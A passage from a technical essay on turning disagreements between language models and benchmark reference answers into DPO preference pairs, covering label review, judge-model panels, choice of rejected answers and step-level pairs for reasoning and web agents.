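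In the second kind, both answers are defensible. One member wrote that the next day would be day 1 and that they hadn't smoked for over five hours. The member was both setting a quit date and reporting smoking less. Only a rule about which intent takes priority can make one label correct, because no further fact about the writer would.

In the third kind, a right answer exists but the material doesn't contain it. In *Harnessing large language models for reliable automatic Charlson Comorbidity Index scoring*, Borcard, Calek and colleagues (2026) had language models calculate a standard score for the burden of a patient's illnesses from lists of diagnoses at a Swiss hospital. Some lists included kidney failure without its stage, which matters because moderate or severe kidney disease adds two points to the score. A blood test would show the stage, but neither a model nor a doctor can determine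 it from the list.

The second and third kinds both leave no sound basis for choosing one answer in a pair over the other, but one kind needs a rule to settle it and the other needs more information.

### What reviewers found

Rahman and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3 8B on the annotators' labels. On a test set from which they had removed most of the off-topic messages, the model's predictions differed from the labels about 15% of the time. An expert reviewed these cases and found that the model was right in 39%, the label was right in 55%, and both were wrong in 6%. The label was therefore wrong in 45% of the disputed cases, even though two people had labeled every message and a third had settled their differences.

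In Borcard and colleagues' study, three clinicians set reference scores for 200 patients by consensus. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model, gave different scores for 55 of them. The same clinicians reviewed these 55 cases and decided 10 (18.2%) for the model and 27 (49.1%) for their own consensus. They left 18 (32.7%) undecided because the list supported more than one score.

Kim, Son and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Distress Rating in Korean Psycho-Oncology Interviews*, compared three models' ratings with those of psychiatrists who had interviewed 101 cancer patients. The ratings covered 39 items, mostly symptoms. A reviewer judged between 29% and 39% of the mismatches to be ambiguous.

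| Disagreements reviewed | Model right | Reference right | Both wrong | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, test set, about 860 | 39% | 55% | 6% | no such verdict |
| Borcard and colleagues, GPT-OSS-120B, 55 | 18.2% | 49.1% | no such verdict | 32.7% |
| Borcard and colleagues, GPT-5, 51 | 33.3% | 43.1% | no such verdict | 23.5% |
| Kim and colleagues, GPT-4o, 248 | no such verdict | 60.9% | no such verdict | 39.1% |
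| Kim and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 301 | no such verdict | 70.8% | no such verdict | 29.2% |

The available categories affected these results. Kim and colleagues' reviewer could call a mismatch ambiguous, or an overestimate or underestimate by the model. There was no category for a psychiatrist's mistake, so the reviewer could not count any mismatch as an error in the reference. Rahman and colleagues' table of causes has no undecided category, so the messages that fit two intents must have been counted under other causes. The shares are not comparable across studies, and none of them is a good estimate for another benchmark. They do rule out the assumption that the reference is nearly always right when a model disagrees with it.

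Disputes also arise when people define the same label differently. In *Core open science practices in major medical journals*, Vinatier, Freyermuth and colleagues (2026) had students extract facts from 303 medical articles, such as whether the authors offered to share their data. Two students read each article and an expert settled their differences. After a model had done the same task, the expert rechecked selected disagreements and corrected 21 of 66 labels for data sharing, 10 of 60 for reporting guidelines and 10 of 55 for study registration. Vinatier and colleagues attribute many of the data-sharing corrections to differences over definitions rather than to oversight. For example, two careful readers may disagree about whether an offer to share data "on request" counts as sharing.

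### How to run the review

A sound review has five steps. Each of these studies skipped at least one of them.

1. Hide the source of each answer. The reviewer sees the question and the two answers in random order, cut to the same form, because a bare number beside a page of working gives the reference away. Rahman and colleagues' expert went further and relabeled each message without seeing the model's answer. Borcard and colleagues' clinicians knew which score was their own, and they acknowledge that this may have favored the human side.

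2. Have two people review each case separately and a third settle their differences. Hier, Srinivasula and Carrithers (2026), in *Note-Level Phenotyping of Multiple-Sclerosis Notes by a Large Language Model*, used fewer. A senior neurologist and a pre-medical student checked 100 medical notes for 17 findings each and disagreed on 165 of the 1,700 labels. The neurologist then settled all 165 alone, 93 in favor of their own label and 72 in favor of the student's. An expert who reverses 44% of their disputed labels on a second look should not be the only reviewer. Where a full second review costs too much, a sample helps. Kim and colleagues had a second person review 150 cases, and the two agreed on which were ambiguous with a kappa of 0.82. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement.

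3. Allow every verdict that could be true: the model is right, the reference is right, both are defensible, both are wrong, or the case is undecidable. A reviewer who has to pick a winner will pick one even when the material can't support it, and the guess then looks like a finding.

4. Record the reason. Kim and colleagues sorted the clear errors into eight causes and found that misapplied severity thresholds were the most common. Borcard and colleagues traced their undecided cases to missing details, such as the stage of a kidney disease or the treatment for diabetes. A list of reasons lets someone fix a whole class of cases at once, whereas a list of verdicts has to be worked through case by case.

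5. Revise the guideline and go back over the earlier cases. Rahman and colleagues' expert often had to correct messages with two intents, where annotators had struggled with the order of priority. A message about having quit but craving a cigarette, for example, belonged under "cravings", so that a chatbot would offer help with the craving. If reviewers clarify such a rule halfway through and don't return to the start, similar messages end up with opposite labels.

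### Experts, votes and statistical models

Experts can settle questions that need knowledge or a calculation, but they are expensive, and the neurologist's reversals show how unstable a single reading can be. Voting is cheaper, and if three reviewers are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right about 90% of the time. But mistakes aren't independent on a question with a common misconception, so the majority can choose the wrong answer.

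A plain vote also gives a careful reviewer the same weight as a careless one. In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method for estimating each reviewer's reliability without knowing any correct answers. The method starts from the majority verdicts and counts how often each reviewer departs from them. It then recalculates the verdicts, giving more weight to the reliable reviewers, and repeats both steps until the numbers settle. The recalculation uses

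$$P(t \mid v_1,\dots,v_n) \;\propto\; P(t)\prod_{j=1}^{n} P_j(v_j \mid t)$$

Here *t* is the true verdict, *v*ⱼ is reviewer *j*'s verdict, and *P*ⱼ is how often reviewer *j* gives the verdict *v*ⱼ when the truth is *t*. Suppose one reviewer who is right 95% of the time judges the reference correct, and two who are right 60% of the time judge it wrong. If both outcomes were equally likely beforehand, the weights are 0.95 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.152 for a correct reference and 0.05 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.018 for a wrong one. The probability that the reference is correct is therefore about 89%, although a majority vote would have marked it wrong.

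The multiplication assumes that reviewers make mistakes independently of each other, given the correct answer. Judge models trained on similar text probably tend to make the same mistakes, and the method would then count one shared mistake as several pieces of evidence. Measuring how much this matters requires checking some cases by hand.

### A panel of judge models

Song, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, tried a panel on HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset in which people chose the more helpful or less harmful of two chatbot replies. The choices are mostly matters of taste rather than correctness, but some labels are hard to defend. In one test pair, a user who has been drinking asks about driving home. The reply labeled as preferred suggests trying to drive first as a test, while the rejected reply advises against driving drunk and offers to call a car.

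To find such cases, Song and colleagues had a model estimate the probability of each recorded label, first with the pair alone and then with a similar labeled pair as an example. They flagged the 450 of 8,552 test pairs where the examples shifted the probability most unusually in either direction. A judge model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then compared each flagged pair with the similar pair that had most reduced the label's probability. They instructed it to report only objectively wrong labels and to leave toss-ups alone. It confirmed 191 errors, some of them in the comparison pairs. Song and colleagues then gave the same comparisons to Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.8. At least two of the three judges confirmed 118 errors, and all three confirmed 38.

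As a check, Song and colleagues asked three other models which reply was better and counted how often they rejected the human label:

| Test pairs | Number | Models that rejected the human label |
|---|---|---|
| All | 8,548 | 35–39% |
| Flagged, then cleared by Gemini | 275 | 53–61% |
| Errors confirmed by Gemini | 191 | 73–83% |
| Errors confirmed by at least two judges | 118 | 79–91% |
| Errors confirmed by all three judges | 38 | 87–95% |

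The steady rise suggests that agreement among judges identifies worse labels. But the judges and the other models may share biases, as Song and colleagues acknowledge, and no person checked the verdicts.

Song and colleagues attribute the judges' differences mainly to strictness, but their figures fit that explanation poorly. Gemini found an error in 38.4% of the comparisons, Llama in 35.0% and Claude in 25.2%. If Gemini and Llama ranked the cases in the same order and differed only in where they drew the line, they would agree on about 97% of them. Each pair of judges agreed on only 60% to 68%, while random verdicts at the same three rates would agree on 53% to 57%. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is therefore about 0.3 at best, far below the 0.82 that Kim and colleagues' two reviewers reached on a different task. Gemini also changed its own verdict on 9 of 99 training pairs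 when asked again.

One judge's verdict is therefore a weak reason to reverse a label when building pairs. Unanimous agreement is a better reason, but only 38 cases had it, and requiring it would leave many real errors uncorrected.

### What cleaning changed after retraining

Song and colleagues also audited the training half of HH-RLHF, with Gemini as the only judge. They flagged 8,500 of 160,800 pairs, and Gemini confirmed 3,873 as faulty. They then trained Qwen3.5-9B with DPO on four versions of the data. For the "repaired" version, they swapped the two replies where Gemini found the label reversed and deleted the pair where it found neither order right. This version has two figures because they trained on it twice. Accuracy is the share of test pairs that the trained model ranked correctly by DPO's own measure, and the last column uses Gemini's corrected labels.

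| Training data | Pairs | Accuracy, original test labels | Accuracy, 142 reversed test labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncleaned | 160,490 | 68.45% | 69.01% |
| Confirmed errors deleted | 156,660 | 68.76% | 71.83% |
| Confirmed errors repaired | 159,516 | 68.96% and 68.55% | 70.42% and 72.54% |
| Flagged pairs deleted without a judge | 152,146 | 68.79% | 72.54% |

The gains are small. The best overall result is half a percentage point above the result from the uncleaned data, and the two repaired runs differ from each other by almost as much. On the 142 reversed labels, the largest gain is five pairs. In a more careful comparison, training continued from a shared checkpoint with five random seeds for each version. Repair added 3.6 points on the reversed labels, where every repaired run beat every uncleaned one, but only 0.15 points on the whole corrected test set.

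The experiment doesn't show whether repairing is better than deleting. The deletion run used an earlier build of the training software. Compared with the repair run on the same build, it scored slightly higher on the original labels (68.76% against 68.55%) and slightly lower on the reversed ones. The version without a judge did about as well as the others, although it excluded 4,969 pairs that Gemini had judged consistent.

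There is stronger evidence that the labels confirmed as wrong conflicted with the rest of the data. After training on the uncleaned data, which included both groups, the model ranked the two replies in the recorded order for 71% of a clean sample of pairs but only 41% of the confirmed errors. It had learned from the other pairs to prefer the replies that the faulty labels rejected.

Rahman and colleagues also retrained their model after corrections and found little change. On the corrected test set, the model scored 0.88 when trained without the corrections and 0.86 when trained with them, on a scale where 1 is perfect. But the expert had changed only 102 training labels, about 0.5% of the total, compared with 588 in a validation set a third of the size.

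### Errors that the model and the reference share

Rahman and colleagues probably misread the low count in the training set as a sign that the annotators were rarely wrong. They had split one pool of messages at random into training and validation sets, so the two should have had similar error rates. At the validation rate, the training set would contain about 1,760 wrong labels. The model had gone through the training messages up to five times, and its predictions matched 99.3% of their labels. It had probably learned most of the wrong labels too, so they never appeared as disagreements for the expert to review. A model that has not trained on the questions is therefore better suited to finding disputes.

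The same problem exists to a lesser degree on unseen questions, because a mistake shared by the model and the reference creates no dispute to review. Medical researchers argued over this in the 1990s, when laboratories were comparing new DNA-based tests for chlamydia with the older method of growing the bacteria. Where the two methods disagreed, the laboratories ran a further test and revised the reference, a procedure known as discrepant analysis. The statistician Alula Hadgu criticized it in *The Lancet* in 1996. Retesting only the disagreements can raise the new test's measured accuracy but never lower it, because some apparent mistakes are reclassified as successes while apparent successes go unchecked.

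A made-up benchmark of 1,000 questions shows the size of the effect. Suppose 80 of its reference answers are wrong. The model gives the same wrong answer on 30 of those questions, the right answer on 40, and a different wrong answer on 10. It answers 820 of the other 920 questions correctly.

| | Answers counted as correct | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Against the original references | 820 + 30 | 85% |
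| After a perfect review of all 150 disagreements | 820 + 30 + 40 | 89% |
| True accuracy | 820 + 40 | 86% |

The reviewers made no mistakes, and yet the score moved from one point too low to three points too high.

The remedy is to also review some of the questions on which the model and the reference agree. In the example, they agree on 850 questions and are both wrong on 30 of them, or 3.5%. A random sample of 200 agreements would contain about seven such errors, enough to estimate the total and correct the score. If the sample contained none, the true rate would probably be below 1.5%. Mixing the sample with the disputes also helps with blinding, because the reviewer can no longer assume that every case is disputed.

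Song and colleagues had Gemini judge randomly chosen pairs, and it found fault with 18.4% of the test pairs and 14.9% of the training pairs. If those rates hold throughout, about 1,570 test labels and about 24,000 training labels are wrong by Gemini's standard. The audit of flagged pairs found 191 wrong test labels. The cleaning dealt with fewer than 4,000 training pairs, which may be one reason why retraining changed so little.

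Agreement between people can also hide shared errors. Hier and colleagues accepted without further review all 1,535 labels on which the neurologist and the student agreed. They later found support in the notes for some findings that GPT-5.2 had reported and the reference lacked, but they left the reference unchanged.

Errors shared with the reference answer affect training as well as scores, because developers often sample several answers to each question. If four of them repeat the reference's mistake and the fifth is correct, the correct one becomes the rejected answer.

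### What to do with the pair

Dropping a disputed pair is the safest choice. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Q-Reflector*, where they trained a model to check the work of software agents that operate a phone. The model sees the screen before and after an action, such as a tap on a menu, and judges whether the action worked and helped with the task. GPT-5.2 drafted verdicts on the training examples, and the researchers checked and corrected them, leaving 880 examples with audited labels. For each example, they sampled five responses from the model in training. Responses whose verdicts matched the label could become chosen answers, and those with the opposite verdict could become rejected answers, with at most two rejected answers per example. They excluded examples if people still disagreed about the label or if the samples did not include both a right and a wrong response.

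This gave 559 pairs. Since each example could supply one or two, between 321 and 600 of the 880 examples supplied none. Guo and colleagues don't report how many of those were disputed, and the number may be small, because a model that gives the same verdict five times also produces no pair. They also didn't train a version with the disputed examples left in, so their results can't show whether dropping them helped. The main risk of dropping every disputed example is that the model would have few complicated cases to learn from. Borcard and colleagues found that disputes were most common among the sickest patients.

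Swapping the two answers keeps the pair, but it requires showing both that the reference is wrong and that the model's answer is right. Even a correct swap adds little, because the model already gave the correct answer and may never have been likely to make the reference's mistake. A wrong swap can do more harm than a correct one does good, since it trains the model away from a correct reference. A swap therefore needs stronger evidence than one judge's opinion. Swaps make more sense for a dataset like HH-RLHF, where both replies came from elsewhere and the model in training may still prefer the worse one.

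A soft label records the probability that the chosen answer is better, say 70%. The loss is then lowest at a limited gap between the two answers, as it is when raters split over a taste pair. Soft labels suit cases where reviewers lean one way and cannot get more evidence. A 50% label only discourages the model from changing the relative probability of the two answers. For the patient with kidney failure of unknown stage, it would preserve the model's habit of guessing. A better pair would have a chosen answer that points out the missing stage and a rejected answer that guesses a score.

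Splitting the prompt works best when both answers are defensible because the question leaves something out. For the Arabic benchmark question about copying out the alphabet five times, one new version can specify the English alphabet, with 130 chosen and 140 rejected, and the other can specify the Arabic alphabet, with 140 chosen and 130 rejected. Because each number is chosen once and rejected once, the model can't do well on both pairs by favoring one number and has to use the added words. Someone has to write and check both versions, and the model should answer each one again, since it may no longer make the mistake once the question is clear. The original wording can also stay in the training data if the chosen answer is a question about which alphabet is meant.

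## Choosing the rejected answer

Once review has confirmed a model error, developers can use the failed output unchanged as the rejected answer. They can also sample the question again and pick a different wrong answer, take one from a weaker model, insert a mistake into a correct answer, or reject only the part of a solution that went wrong. The choice determines which text training makes less likely, and some wrong answers are hardly worth training against.

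### Errors the model never makes

DPO measures changes in probability as ratios. Suppose a model asked for the capital of Australia answers "Sydney" 30% of the time and "Toronto" once in a trillion. Cutting either answer's probability to a twentieth of its value adds 0.3 to the margin at β = 0.1. The loss falls equally in both cases, but the cut to "Sydney" frees 28.5 percentage points of probability for other answers, while the cut to "Toronto" frees almost none and leaves the model answering as before.

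An improbable answer is also easy to push down further. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) points out that the margin can grow without limit as the rejected answer's probability approaches zero, whatever happens to the chosen answer. A pair with an implausible rejected answer can therefore look well learned even though the model still makes its real mistake. As an extreme case, *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) uses an empty string as the rejected answer in its DPO pairs for GSM8K and the trivia dataset TriviaQA. A model hardly ever gives an empty answer to a word problem, so these pairs carry no information about the mistakes it does make.

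For long answers, the probability of the exact text is a poor guide to choosing the rejected answer, since any particular 300-token solution is extremely unlikely, even one the model has just written. A better guide is how often the model makes that kind of mistake, because a parameter change that makes one solution less likely also makes similar solutions less likely.

### Sources of wrong answers

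The recorded error is the natural default for the rejected answer because the model produced it. Some evidence from chat tasks supports this. Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, trained LLaMA-2-7B-Chat on pairs from several sources, using a reward model to pick the best and worst of five samples. They measured win rates on AlpacaEval, where a judge model compares answers with those of a version of GPT-4. Pairs from the model's own samples raised its win rate from 12.6% to 22.4%, while pairs from two other models raised it only to 15.9% and 15.5%. A smaller model, LLaMA-3.2-1B, did slightly better on pairs from Gemma-2-9B (24.6%) than on its own (22.8%). The chosen and rejected answers both changed source in these comparisons, so the results can't show how much of the benefit came from the rejected one.

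A single recorded error may be a one-off. Sampling 20 answers to the question shows which mistake the model repeats. If eight answers are right, seven are 48 and the other five all differ, then 48 is the mistake to train against, and a randomly chosen failure would be 48 only seven times in twelve. This argument rests on arithmetic, not experiments. A wrong reference answer also causes repeated failures, so someone should recheck the reference before training against a frequent "wrong" answer.

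A weaker model makes many mistakes, and they are easy to collect. Huang and Goyal tested a crude version of this approach, in which the chosen answer always came from Gemma-2-9B and the rejected one always came from the weaker Mistral-7B. They trained two models this way and evaluated each on four measures. In six of the eight comparisons, the trained model did worse than the starting model. Part of the problem was that some pairs had the better answer marked as rejected. When a reward model scored the answers in each pair, it rated Mistral's higher in roughly 30% of cases. Training LLaMA-3.2-1B on the reward model's labels gave a win rate of 20.0%, compared with 10.3% when Gemma's answer was always the chosen one.

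A benchmark removes that problem, because the weaker model's answer goes into a pair only if it fails. But the two models also differ in style. Gemma used more emojis, for example, and the trained models picked up such habits. The weaker model may also make mistakes that the stronger model stopped making long ago. Even so, the developers of Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 took their rejected answers from a much weaker model.

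### Writing an error into a correct answer

Rao, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *SeaPO*, had models spoil good answers on purpose. They started from UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 64,000 prompts with four answers each, one of which GPT-4 had scored as the best. The model in training rewrote that answer to include one of three kinds of error: a wrong fact or calculation, a flaw in logic, or a hallucination, meaning an invented detail. Rao and colleagues then trained it to prefer the originals, mostly with KTO, which learns from single answers. For comparison, they trained on UltraFeedback's own lower-scored answers. The figures are averages of seven scores in mathematics, reasoning, coding, knowledge and truthfulness:

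| Model | Before training | Original rejected answers | Injected errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 49.1 | 48.1 | 51.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.3 | 65.7 | 70.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 71.3 | 71.5 | 73.3 |
| Llama3-8B | 57.3 | 58.4 | 60.9 |

With DPO instead of KTO, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 69.4 on injected errors and 64.8 on the original rejected answers.

Much of the gain comes from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions that accounts for two of the seven scores. The average of the other five fell from 62.6 to 61.0 for Llama3-8B. For Qwen2.5-7B, it rose from 69.7 to 72.0, mostly because the model's score on the MATH competition problems improved by nine points.

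The experiment mainly compares pairs in which the rejected answer is reliably worse with pairs in which that is often doubtful, so it doesn't show that invented errors are better than a model's own. UltraFeedback's rejected answers came from other models, and nobody had confirmed that they were wrong. A judge model found logical errors in 11,249 of them and in 45,815 of the answers rewritten to contain one. A developer with confirmed benchmark errors already has reliable pairs and will probably benefit less from injecting errors. Injection is more useful when a strong model rarely fails or when no grader can confirm its failures.

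The injected error also has to be plausible, which depends on the model that writes it. When a 1.5-billion-parameter model wrote the errors for Qwen2.5-7B, the average rose only to 66.4, compared with 70.2 when the 7B model wrote its own and 71.0 when a 72B model wrote them. Asking for errors without naming a type raised the average to 68.5. The best mixture of named types raised it to 70.7, though the balance of error types can have side effects.

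### How bad the rejected answer should be

In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) found that pairing the best and worst of a prompt's sampled answers works well with a few samples but less well with many. They scored answers to chat prompts with a reward model, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with DPO on the highest- and lowest-scored ones, and measured its AlpacaEval win rate, corrected for answer length. The win rate was 45.2% with 5 samples per prompt, 46.9% with 20, 43.0% with 60 and 42.0% with 400.

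To find out why, they treated the scores for each prompt as a bell curve and picked answers at seven points along it: the lowest, the highest, the mean, and one and two standard deviations to either side. That gives 21 possible pairings, and they trained four models on each. The rejected answer generally worked best at two standard deviations below the mean. With 400 samples, and the highest-scored answer always chosen, Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave these results:

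| Score of the rejected answer | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Lowest of all | 42.0% |
| Two standard deviations below the mean | 49.1% |
| One standard deviation below | 48.3% |
| The mean | 48.2% |
| One standard deviation above | 42.3% |
| Two standard deviations above | 28.4% |

About nine answers in 400 score more than two standard deviations below the mean, so an answer at that point is poor but not freakishly rare. The lowest of 400 is an outlier, another example of an error the model hardly ever makes. Pairing the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one also produced the lowest training loss of the pairings that Xiao and colleagues tracked. The model quickly learns to tell such answers apart, so the pair's weight in the gradient shrinks and the model learns little more from it.

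The table also shows that results differ by less than a point when the rejected answer is anywhere from the mean to two standard deviations below it. This helps explain why a simpler method from the same study works. It uses the worst of five random samples as the rejected answer and the best of all samples as the chosen one. Xiao and colleagues describe the worst of five as a stand-in for the point two standard deviations below the mean. In a normal distribution, it averages only about 1.2 standard deviations below, but that is still well within the range where results barely differ. With this method, all four models improved as the number of samples grew, except for a slight drop in one between 100 and 200 samples.

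SeaPO reports a similar pattern for errors injected at four levels of severity. Rao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on each level, and its average score rose from 64.3 to 66.4 with minor errors, 67.4 with moderate ones and 68.5 with major ones. Critical errors, which left an answer almost entirely wrong, raised the average only to 64.4.

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, argue that the rejected answer matters much less than the chosen one. When they kept the chosen answers fixed and varied the quality of the rejected ones, performance barely changed, whereas better chosen answers helped consistently. That fits the flat middle of Xiao and colleagues' table, though not its two ends. Pan and colleagues also worked out which model DPO would reach at the exact minimum of its loss, assuming that chosen and rejected answers are independent draws:

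$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \left(\frac{p_+(y \mid x)}{p_-(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta} \pi_0(y \mid x)$$

Here *p*₊ and *p*₋ are how often the answer *y* appears among the chosen and the rejected answers, and π₀ is the frozen starting model. At β = 0.1 the exponent is 10, so an answer that is twice as common among the chosen answers as among the rejected ones has its probability multiplied by 1,024 before rescaling. A wrong answer that appears only on the rejected side ends up with probability zero, however rarely it appears there. For a wrong answer that appears on neither side, the fraction is zero over zero, so the formula gives no value. Even in theory, it therefore matters that the data include the model's actual mistakes. Real training also stops well short of the exact minimum, so including the frequent mistakes is more urgent than including the rare ones.

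A benchmark grader usually gives only a pass or a fail, with no score for ranking the failures. Choosing a failure at random is then reasonable, and searching hundreds of them for the most absurd one is likely to be counterproductive. Some ranking can still help. In *Learning from Saturated Data* (2026), a model judged its own answers to hard questions against one another. Single-attempt accuracy was 5.4 points higher when the best-judged correct answer was paired with the worst-judged wrong one than when correct and wrong answers were paired at random. This doesn't contradict the sweet-spot result if the pool was small. The experiment kept questions that the model solved at least once in eight attempts, and the worst of eight samples isn't much of an outlier. The ranking also changed which correct answer was chosen, and the gain may have come from that.

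### Distance between the two answers

Two answers can differ in ways that have nothing to do with correctness, such as length, tone or layout, and training can't tell which difference was the point. Huang and Goyal's measure, the distance-calibrated reward margin or DCRM, compares the useful difference with the total:

$$\text{DCRM} = \frac{\sigma(\Delta r) - 0.5}{\Delta e + \Delta p + 1}$$

Δ*r* is the chosen answer's lead in reward score, and σ is the same function as in the DPO loss. Δ*e* is the edit distance, the number of token insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one answer into the other. Δ*p* is the gap between the two answers' log-probabilities under the starting model. For the same reward lead, DCRM is higher when the two answers differ less. Suppose two pairs each have a lead of 2, which makes the numerator 0.38. If the answers in one pair differ by 20 token edits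 and 5 units of log-probability, its DCRM is 0.38/26, or about 0.015. If those in the other differ by 400 edits and 50 units, its DCRM is 0.38/451, or about 0.0008.

Across the models that Huang and Goyal trained, a dataset's average DCRM had a correlation of 0.59 with the gain on AlpacaEval, compared with 0.43 for the score lead alone. They then picked the pair with the highest DCRM for each prompt from existing samples, which improved the AlpacaEval result in all six settings they tried, by between 0.05 and 4.5 points. The exact formula is less certain than the idea behind it. In one setting, leaving out edit distance raised the AlpacaEval win rate from 22.4% to 24.0% but lowered the score on another chat benchmark. Leaving out the reward score cut the win rate to 14.8%, because the method then picked answers that were nearly identical, including in quality.

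This is compatible with the finding that a fairly large gap in quality is good, because Xiao and colleagues varied the gap in score, while DCRM penalises the gap in wording. The ideal pair would differ clearly in quality and little in anything else. With a pass-or-fail grader, the difference in score is the same for every correctly ordered pair, so DCRM amounts to pairing the correct and wrong answers to a question that are most alike. *Hard Negative Sample-Augmented DPO Post-Training for Small Language Models* (2025) follows a similar principle in mathematics, using a small verifier to find solutions that are sound except for a single logical flaw. However, training on nearly identical answers can lower the probability of both. Huang and Goyal's evidence also comes from general chat, so their figures may not hold for mathematics or code.

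### Rejecting one step instead of the whole solution

A long solution may be correct up to one bad step. Suppose a shop sells pens at $3 each with 20% off orders above $50, and the question is what 20 pens cost. A model writes:

1. 20 pens at $3 each cost $60.
2. $60 is more than $50, so the discount applies.
3. 20% of $60 is $20.
4. $60 − $20 = $40.

Only step 3 is wrong. Step 4 does correct arithmetic on the wrong number from step 3. If the whole solution becomes the rejected answer, training lowers the probability of all four steps.

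Step-DPO, which Xin Lai and colleagues introduced in 2024, rejects only the first wrong step. As *Full-Step-DPO* (2025) describes it, the prompt of each pair consists of the question and the correct steps so far. The chosen answer is a correct next step and the rejected answer is the wrong one. Here the prompt would end after step 2, with "20% of $60 is $12" as the chosen answer and "20% of $60 is $20" as the rejected one. With *c* for the correct steps so far and *s*₊ and *s*₋ for the two continuations, the loss is

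$$L = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(s_+ \mid x, c)}{\pi_0(s_+ \mid x, c)} - \log\frac{\pi(s_- \mid x, c)}{\pi_0(s_- \mid x, c)}\right]\right)$$

The first two steps are protected because both answers share them, not because they are in the prompt. If two full solutions began with exactly the same text, the shared tokens would add the same amount to both log-ratios and cancel out, even in ordinary DPO. But separately sampled solutions rarely share their wording, so the correct steps in the failed one don't cancel out. Step-level pairs guarantee the shared beginning and also leave out everything after the mistake.

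The bad step is hard to find because a grader that checks only the final answer doesn't locate it. According to *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), Step-DPO relied on stronger language models to tell good steps from bad ones. Another way is to restart the solution from each step many times and count how often it reaches the correct answer. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) labels steps this way, with at least eight completions per step. These labels can mislead, since a model may recover from a wrong step, or may keep failing after a correct one because the rest of the problem is too hard for it. A third way is to insert errors deliberately at set steps, so that their positions are known from the start. Step-Controlled DPO does this, according to *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026).

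Yang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Med-REFL*, combined restarts with a model's judgment for medical exam questions, where calculation can't check the steps. They grew a tree of solutions and scored each step by taking the number of correct paths through it, subtracting the number of incorrect ones, and dividing by the total. A step with nine correct and three incorrect paths scores 0.5. If one of its branches has one correct path and three incorrect ones, that branch scores −0.5, and the error probably starts there. A language model then picked the first wrong step from the lowest-scoring candidates, and the system tried other branches from the step before it. Yang and colleagues used the results to build pairs that teach recovery. In both answers the model makes a mistake and reconsiders, but it gets back on track in the chosen answer and takes another wrong step in the rejected one.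 Training on these pairs, together with ordinary pairs of correct and incorrect solutions, raised the medical model Huatuo-o1-8B's average over seven benchmarks from 50.8% to 54.4%.

*GPO* (2025) offers a more direct comparison, in which its version of DPO, which concentrates on critical steps, beat ordinary DPO on all seven reported scores by 1.1 to 6.7 points. It also gives a theoretical reason to expect a benefit. An idealised form of step-level DPO amounts to imitating each step with a weight of exp(advantage/β), where a step's advantage is how much it improves on the expected result from that point. A step that makes no difference has a weight of 1, while at β = 0.1 a step that raises the expected success rate by 20 percentage points has a weight of about 7.4, so training focuses on the steps that most improve the expected result.

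### Step-level pairs for agents

The same idea helps with software agents, because a failed attempt at a task may contain dozens of sensible actions and one bad one. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why*, explains how to build step-level pairs for an agent that works in a web browser. A checker passes or fails each action and records the page address, a fingerprint of the page's content and the goal. The code then groups actions from different attempts that match on all three. When one action in a group passed and another failed, the two form a pair.

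In Verma's example, the goal calls for high priority and an agent sets the priority field to "Low". If another attempt reached the same page with the same goal and set the field to "High", that action becomes the chosen answer and "Low" the rejected one. The page and the goal form the prompt. The code pairs every passing action with every failing one, so three passes and two failures on the same page yield six pairs.

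Verma says that pairing whole attempts instead lowers the success rate by about 6.5%, but this figure comes from research on another method, TGPO. The matching has weaknesses too. A fingerprint that changes whenever the page displays a new time will find few matches. Matching pages can also call for different actions. If one agent has already submitted the form and another hasn't, pressing "Submit" may be wrong for the first and right for the second, even though the address, content and goal are identical. To distinguish these cases, the match would have to include the record of earlier actions.

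### Answers that are right for a different prompt

Some failures are good answers to a slightly different request. For example, a prompt may ask for two bullet points and the model may write three accurate ones. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Bidirectional Preference Synthesis*, call such outputs boundary failures. An ordinary pair trains the model to prefer a corrected version with two points over the three-point answer. DPO takes the prompt into account, but all prompts share the same parameters, so this training can also make three-point answers less likely when a prompt asks for three.

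Their remedy is to keep the ordinary pair and add a second one that reverses it. The second pair has a new prompt that the failed answer satisfies, so the failed answer is chosen and the correction is rejected. The English and Arabic versions of the alphabet question use the same design.

Wang and colleagues built their pairs as follows:

1. They sampled three answers from Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 for each of 2,000 prompts with checkable requirements, such as a required keyword or a number of paragraphs. Of the 6,000 answers, 3,420 met some requirements but not all, and 2,428 of those met at least half.
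2. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote a hint about what to fix, and the Qwen model used it to correct its own answer. They kept a correction only if it met every requirement. This gave 1,443 ordinary pairs.
3. Gemini summarised what each failed answer did achieve and decided whether it was suitable for reversal. If so, it wrote a new prompt to match. The prompt had to read like a normal request, and could neither quote the answer nor simply drop the requirements that the answer had missed.
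4. A separate judging step checked that the failed answer fully satisfied the new prompt and that the correction was clearly worse for it. Of 316 candidates, 282 passed.

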